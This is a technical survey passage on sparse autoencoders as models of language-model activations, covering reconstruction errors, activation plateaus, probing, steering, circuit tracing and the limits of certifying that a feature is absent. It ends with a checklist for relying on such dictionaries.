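In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom took SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained on 128-token passages and tested them on 1,024-token passages. The results were reasonable up to position 128. At later positions, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the model's loss all rose sharply, especially with SAEs in the early layers.

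SAE reconstructions also hurt GPT-2 small's performance on a reading test in which the model reads 20 sentences of a children's story and fills in a missing noun. Its accuracy was normally 42 percent. It fell to almost zero with reconstructions in an early layer, and to about two thirds of its normal level with reconstructions in a later layer.

Anders and Bloom suggest reasons for SAE errors ranging from poor training to wrong assumptions behind SAEs, but the failure on long texts could happen even if those assumptions are right. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position, so an SAE that wasn't trained on position 500 couldn't learn a direction for it. This explanation is most convincing for the SAE before the first layer, because the position vector is a much smaller part of later activations.

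### Reconstruction errors against random noise

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors, which he called pathological, changed GPT-2 small's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, measured by KL divergence. He tested this on about 2 million tokens, replacing each activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. If SAE errors were unstructured noise, both replacements should have changed the predictions about equally.

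The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one position, so errors that build up over many tokens could not explain it. Many of the reconstructions did about as much harm as random points, while others did far more.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, started from a theory about superposition. When features overlap, each active feature interferes slightly with the others, and a network that computes with such features should have some way to suppress that interference. Small random perturbations should therefore have little effect, and perturbations concentrated on a few features should have a larger effect.

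They gave GPT-2 10-token passages and turned the last token's activation at layer 1 (counting from 0) in a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. When they started from a real activation and turned it in a random direction, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this an activation plateau. When they started from a covariance-matched Gaussian vector instead, the predictions changed immediately.

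Rotating an activation by 40 degrees creates a squared error of 2 − 2cos 40°, or 47 percent, of its squared length. The network can therefore tolerate large errors in some directions, so a small change in its output doesn't show that a modelled activation is accurate.

Plateaus are also weak evidence for superposition. A commenter on the report argued that plateaus would appear in any network that works well on ordinary text, because similar inputs produce similar activations and usually need similar outputs. Heimersheim agreed that the results couldn't show whether superposition was present, but thought some mechanism still had to correct the errors.

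Heimersheim and Mendel also found that plateaus ended sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a Gaussian vector. This seemed to confirm the prediction about perturbations concentrated on a few features.

### A better baseline

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from x towards a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which weakens the original activation as well as introducing the target. Lee and Heimersheim instead perturbed x along the difference between two unrelated activations. They used perturbations up to 101 units long at layer 6, where the average distance between two activations is about 82.

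When the direction was the difference between two unrelated activations, the network's average response at layer 6 was similar whether those activations were real or Gaussian. Under the sparse linear model, the difference between two real activations is a sum of features, while the difference between two Gaussian vectors has no such structure. The similar responses therefore gave little sign of sparse features beyond the covariance. However, the difference between two real activations could involve a hundred or more features, which may be too many to reveal a special response to any one of them. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

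The new baseline also removed most of Gurnee's anomaly. SAE reconstructions usually changed the predictions about as much as covariance-matched perturbations of the same size, although the match varied between layers.

A rough calculation shows why Gurnee's random points were so harmless. If the variance of the nth principal component is proportional to 1/n in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the first 50 components contain 62 percent of the variance of covariance-matched noise, but only 6.5 percent of the variance of isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Most of Gurnee's noise would therefore have fallen in directions where activations hardly vary, and the network may make little use of those. His result shows that SAE errors are not isotropic noise, but they could still resemble Gaussian noise with the covariance of the activations.

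Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed activations along the decoder directions of inactive latents. The directions from every SAE had more effect than isotropic ones, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects.

### Activations built from a bag of latents

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* asked whether a real activation is just a "bag" of latents, with no important relationships between them. The researchers took the active latents of a real activation, about 21 on average, and replaced them while keeping their strengths. They used three recipes:

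- *Random latents.* Any latents could serve as replacements.
- *Matched frequency.* Each replacement was active about as often as the original latent.
- *Matched frequency and similarity.* The strongest latent's replacement had a similar frequency, and its cosine similarity with the original was close to 0.42, the average between two real activations. The other replacements had the same similarities to the new strongest latent as the original latents had to the old one.

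The researchers then moved real activations at layer 1 towards these synthetic targets and recorded where the final layer's response rose most steeply. The table compares each type of target with real activations. The gap is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, so 0 means a perfect match.

| Target | Average distance at steepest rise | Gap by distance moved | Gap by share of the way to the target |
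|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Matched frequency and similarity | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Matched frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

When measured by distance, the random bag behaved almost as differently from real activations as the Gaussian did, and matching both frequency and similarity removed most of the gap. The paper concludes that real activations are not simple bags of latents. But much of the improvement came from placing the targets closer to the starting point. The last column removes the effect of distance, and there the random bag did slightly better than both matched recipes, although the paper's text describes it as worse.

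The last column provides better evidence that SAE latents capture something beyond covariance, since all three recipes came much closer to real activations than the Gaussian did. What the latents capture could still be fairly simple. The strongest latent contributed about half of the total latent activation, and at such an early layer it may mostly identify the current token. A synthetic activation with one dominant latent might then look like a different token, whatever the other latents are.

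The researchers also looked for plateaus around the synthetic activations. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Synthetic activations with matched frequency and similarity did about as well as Gaussian vectors, and those with only matched frequency did worse. SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so most of the difference comes from how the synthetic activations combine latents. This counts against the assumption that latents are independent, rather than the assumption that activations are sparse sums of latents.

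### Larger models

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, modelled activations without assuming sparsity. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. To reconstruct an activation, they mixed it with an equal amount of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise. These reconstructions raised Llama's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstructions.

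So a reconstruction doesn't need to come from a sparse code for the network to use it. But the two methods compared didn't keep the same amount of information about the original activation. With equal parts signal and noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, the noisy activation can carry up to about 2,000 bits, while a code with 50 active latents carries about 800 by the earlier estimate.

Luo and colleagues also generated activations from pure noise and found them nearly indistinguishable from real ones by Fréchet distance and in plots of the first two principal components. Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would also score almost perfectly. Running the generated activations through the rest of Llama would be a stricter test.

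Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the prediction that networks respond more strongly to single features than to mixtures. They measured how far they had to push an activation along each of two directions, and along mixtures of the two, before its plateau ended. If u and v are the two parts of a mixture, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone, the edge of the plateau follows

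uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

At p = 2, mixing the directions makes no difference. At higher p, a mixture needs a larger push, so the network is more sensitive to the separate directions.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.28 for SAE latents and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control, including a covariance-matched one. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, but the researchers tested SAE latents only in Gemma.

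The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, the equation implies that an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, or only 4 percent larger at p = 2.28. Imperfect estimates of the directions could hide a stronger effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The SAE result covers only the 33 most active latents in one layer, so it provides little evidence about rare ones. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

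*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that large models respond to structure beyond covariance. It compares real activations with covariance-matched Gaussian ones in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grew a little longer from layer to layer, while Gaussian ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where growth best separated the two in each model, a random real activation grew more than a random Gaussian one 96 to 99.7 percent of the time.

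After more layers, the Gaussian activations began to grow at nearly the normal rate, which suggests that the network gradually corrects them. A modelled activation could therefore be wrong at one layer and still produce fairly normal behaviour later. The layers also tended to push pairs of real activations apart, while pairs of synthetic ones usually stayed in the same region.

These differences may not come from sparse features, and Finlayson and colleagues didn't test activations built from SAE latents. Testing them would show whether they grow like real activations or shrink like Gaussian ones.

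## Which uses of sparse dictionaries depend on the assumption

A dictionary can be useful even if the sparse linear model is wrong, because most uses rely on only some of the model's claims. Finding new patterns in data relies on very few of them, while certifying that a network lacks a certain kind of feature relies on nearly all.

| Use | What has to be true | What can fail without much harm |
|---|---|---|
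| Finding unsuspected patterns | Some latents respond to recognisable properties | Almost everything else, if people check the findings by other means |
| Detecting a known concept | A few latents track the concept on every kind of text the detector will meet | The fit for unrelated concepts |
| Steering the output | Adding a direction has the intended effect | Sparsity and a complete dictionary |
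| Tracing a circuit | The latents match what the network uses, and the residual matters little on the prompts studied | The fit on other prompts |
| Certifying absence | Additivity, sparsity, one dictionary for all inputs, recovery of the true directions and a small residual | Only the independence of the coefficients |

### Finding patterns nobody has specified

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The tasks where SAEs had done well require finding an unknown concept, while in those where they had lost to simpler methods, a person names the concept at the start, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs.

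One of their examples is earlier work led by Movva on why some news headlines get more engagement than others. The method trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, picks the latents that best predict engagement, and has a language model describe each one. These descriptions are the hypotheses. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful.

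Using an SAE to generate hypotheses depends little on the sparse linear model because researchers can check each hypothesis without the SAE. If a latent seems to respond to protests, they can label the headlines that mention protests and measure their engagement directly, even if the latent missed half of them. A bad latent wastes some effort, but a test on fresh data will usually expose it. Since discovery can succeed even if the model is wrong, its success is weak evidence that activations are sparse sums of features.

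### False discoveries among thousands of latents

A search through thousands of latents will find some that correlate with a label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tries to limit these false discoveries with the knockoff method from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016).

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. It has the same distribution as the original and the same relationship to the other variables, but the researcher generates it without looking at the label. A single model then predicts the label from the originals and the knockoffs together. Each variable's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a variable adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of very negative scores therefore indicates how many of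 the very positive ones are false. The method selects all variables with W ≥ t, using the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number of variables with W ≥ t) ≤ q

The expected share of false discoveries is then at most q.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M and tested which ones helped classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents could have had equally large negative scores under the formula.

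The guarantee holds only if the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables. Candès and colleagues say that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge", since older methods instead assume a model of how the label depends on the variables. Enkhbayar assumed that the latents follow a Gaussian distribution, which poorly describes variables that are often exactly zero, and the fit worsens as the latents become sparser. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on 5.2 percent of inputs. If its strength were constant when active, its excess kurtosis would be about 14, compared with zero for a Gaussian.

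Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution. They also cite examples with heavy-tailed data where matching only the means and covariances fails to control the rate. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the true rate for the 129 latents could still be below 10 percent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

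The method limits false discoveries, not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75 percent of the latents carry no relevant signal. If two latents split one feature, each could add little to the other, and the method could miss both. Selection also doesn't show that a latent is a sparse feature. The method works on any variables, including principal components, and the latent with the highest score was active on 74 percent of inputs.

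### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on SAE latents to ordinary probes, which are trained directly on activations. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For the main results, they used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each prompt.

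Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score overstates their value. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With noisy labels or shifted texts, validation data would have been misleading, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

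| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower with them |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels at risk of being wrong | No average gain at any level |
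| Shifted texts | 8 datasets with translated or otherwise altered test prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, but only 0.64 on French translations of them. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Removing seemingly irrelevant latents from the probe recovered only a small part of the loss, so the main problem was that the relevant latent didn't generalise.

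The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes beat ordinary baseline probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token. Letting the SAE probes use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised that share to 19.6 percent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Adding ordinary probes that combined information from all tokens lowered the share to 8.7 percent.

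Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe on the best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

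The team also trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions. On data like the training set, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes on the original activations. On the new data, they scored 0.048 lower with the public SAEs and 0.039 lower with the SAEs trained further on chats. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that helps to recognise harmful requests, and this loss was hardly visible on data like the training set.

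Neither study refutes the sparse linear model. Harmful intent might depend on many features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of latents for it. Kantamneni and colleagues add that the true features might give a probe only a small advantage. The results are evidence against using current SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other teams' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

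Both teams did find SAEs helpful for inspecting data, as Peng and colleagues would predict. The Google DeepMind team used a latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this cue before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected grammatical errors in sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as correct, but they could find the same kinds of problem by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. For inspecting data, the advantage of SAEs may be mainly convenience, because public SAEs already come with descriptions of their latents.

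### Steering and tracing circuits

Steering can work even if most of the activation is dense and the dictionary lacks most features, because it only needs a direction that changes the output as intended when added to the activation. Peng and colleagues describe a large comparison by Wu and others in which prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than steering with SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports a test of controlling the language in which a Llama model answers. A direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one computed from SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE.

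Successful steering doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. The same survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Their direction has two parts, one that correlates with a concept but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction changes the output through a route that the network doesn't otherwise use.

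A circuit is a proposed explanation of how features at different points in a network combine to produce an output. Peng and colleagues describe a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" is active before the model starts the second line, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme, and interventions supported this. If the latent had responded to all animals, researchers could not have used it to tell planning from improvisation. Tracing circuits therefore requires more precise latents than steering does.

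The residual also matters more for circuits. If researchers change a latent and pass on only the new reconstruction, they also delete the residual, and the effect mixes both changes. They can avoid this by editing the original activation:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Researchers can edit features by adding D(z′ − z) to the original activation, where D is the decoder matrix, z is the original code and z′ is the edited one. This isolates the effect of the edit by leaving the reconstruction residual unchanged, but the explanation still omits anything the network computes from that residual. An edit that has no effect is also inconclusive, because a second pathway may take over when researchers remove a feature the network uses.

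### Certifying that a feature is absent

Suppose someone searches a dictionary for latents related to deceiving users, finds none, and concludes that the network does not represent deception. Each claim of the sparse linear model, if true, rules out one way this conclusion could be wrong. The network might store the property in magnitudes instead of directions, or in a different direction for each topic. It might use a dense signal that no small set of latents captures. The SAE might have learned the wrong directions, or the property might be in its reconstruction error.

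Even if the dictionary contains the right concept, an inactive latent doesn't show that the concept is absent. For example, the "living room" latent was inactive on French prompts that contained the phrase. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also warns about absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a broader property and the general latent stays inactive.

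A small residual is necessary for certification but not sufficient, because rare features hardly affect an average over inputs. If a feature is active on one input in 100,000 and then contributes a squared length equal to 10 percent of the activations' total variance, it accounts for about one millionth of the variance averaged over all inputs. With an FVU of 0.2, a dictionary could be missing 200,000 such features, and even with an FVU of 0.001 it could be missing 1,000.

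*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem shows that the recovered features are the unique and complete set of concepts inside a model. An ordinary probe can sometimes find a property that was claimed to be absent, but if it finds nothing, the property could still be present in a form the probe can't read.

### Can a false model be good enough?

George Box, whose predictive checks the SAE versions follow, also said that all models are wrong but some are useful. On this instrumental view, a dictionary only needs to work for its purpose, whether or not activations really are sparse sums. Smith and colleagues doubt that networks contain a definite set of true concepts, and similarly argue that a decent approximation could be enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception.

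*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* uses SAE latents to match mathematical statements across formal languages. The latents did better than the original activations when the method gave rare latents more weight, but without this weighting they did worse in 15 of 18 comparisons. A user can measure the benefit directly, without knowing whether the latents are the network's own features.

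The defence works when the user can measure success on cases like those that will come up later. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that methods often succeed locally and then fail under new conditions, because the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one people draw. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, a difference that only a magnet reveals. Likewise, tests of a network can miss differences that other tests would reveal.

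This objection is strongest for certification, which requires claims about everything a network represents. Researchers can count how many known concepts a dictionary captures, but these are concepts that people could name and label, so they are probably simpler and more common than the rest. A dictionary that captured 99 percent of them could still miss most of the others, and no test set exists for concepts that nobody has thought of. The instrumental defence therefore works for discovery, and for detection and steering under tested conditions, but not for certification.

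### Checks before relying on a dictionary

Someone who plans to use a dictionary can start with the checks that take less work and stop when one fails for the intended use. Certification requires passing every check except the fifth, and even then the conclusion applies only to the properties and kinds of input tested.

1. *Simpler methods.* If an ordinary probe or a prompt does as well on new kinds of input, don't use the dictionary for detection or steering.
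2. *Error for each kind of text.* If the error is much higher on the texts that matter, don't use the dictionary for detection or circuits on those texts.
3. *Random-dictionary and covariance-matched baselines.* If they score about as well, don't interpret the latents as features that the network has learned. Discovery can continue if separate data confirm the findings.
4. *Repeated training runs.* If the latents in a proposed circuit have no close match in a second run, don't present them as the network's own units.
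5. *Predictive checks.* If the co-activation statistics fall outside a tolerance set in advance, don't treat the active latents as a list of independent features.
6. *Interventions that keep the residual.* If editing a latent has no more effect than a control edit of the same size, don't steer with it, and don't include it in a circuit without further evidence.
7. *Residual analysis.* If the residual contributes much of the behaviour under study, the circuit is incomplete. If a probe can find the property in the residual, don't certify that the property is absent.
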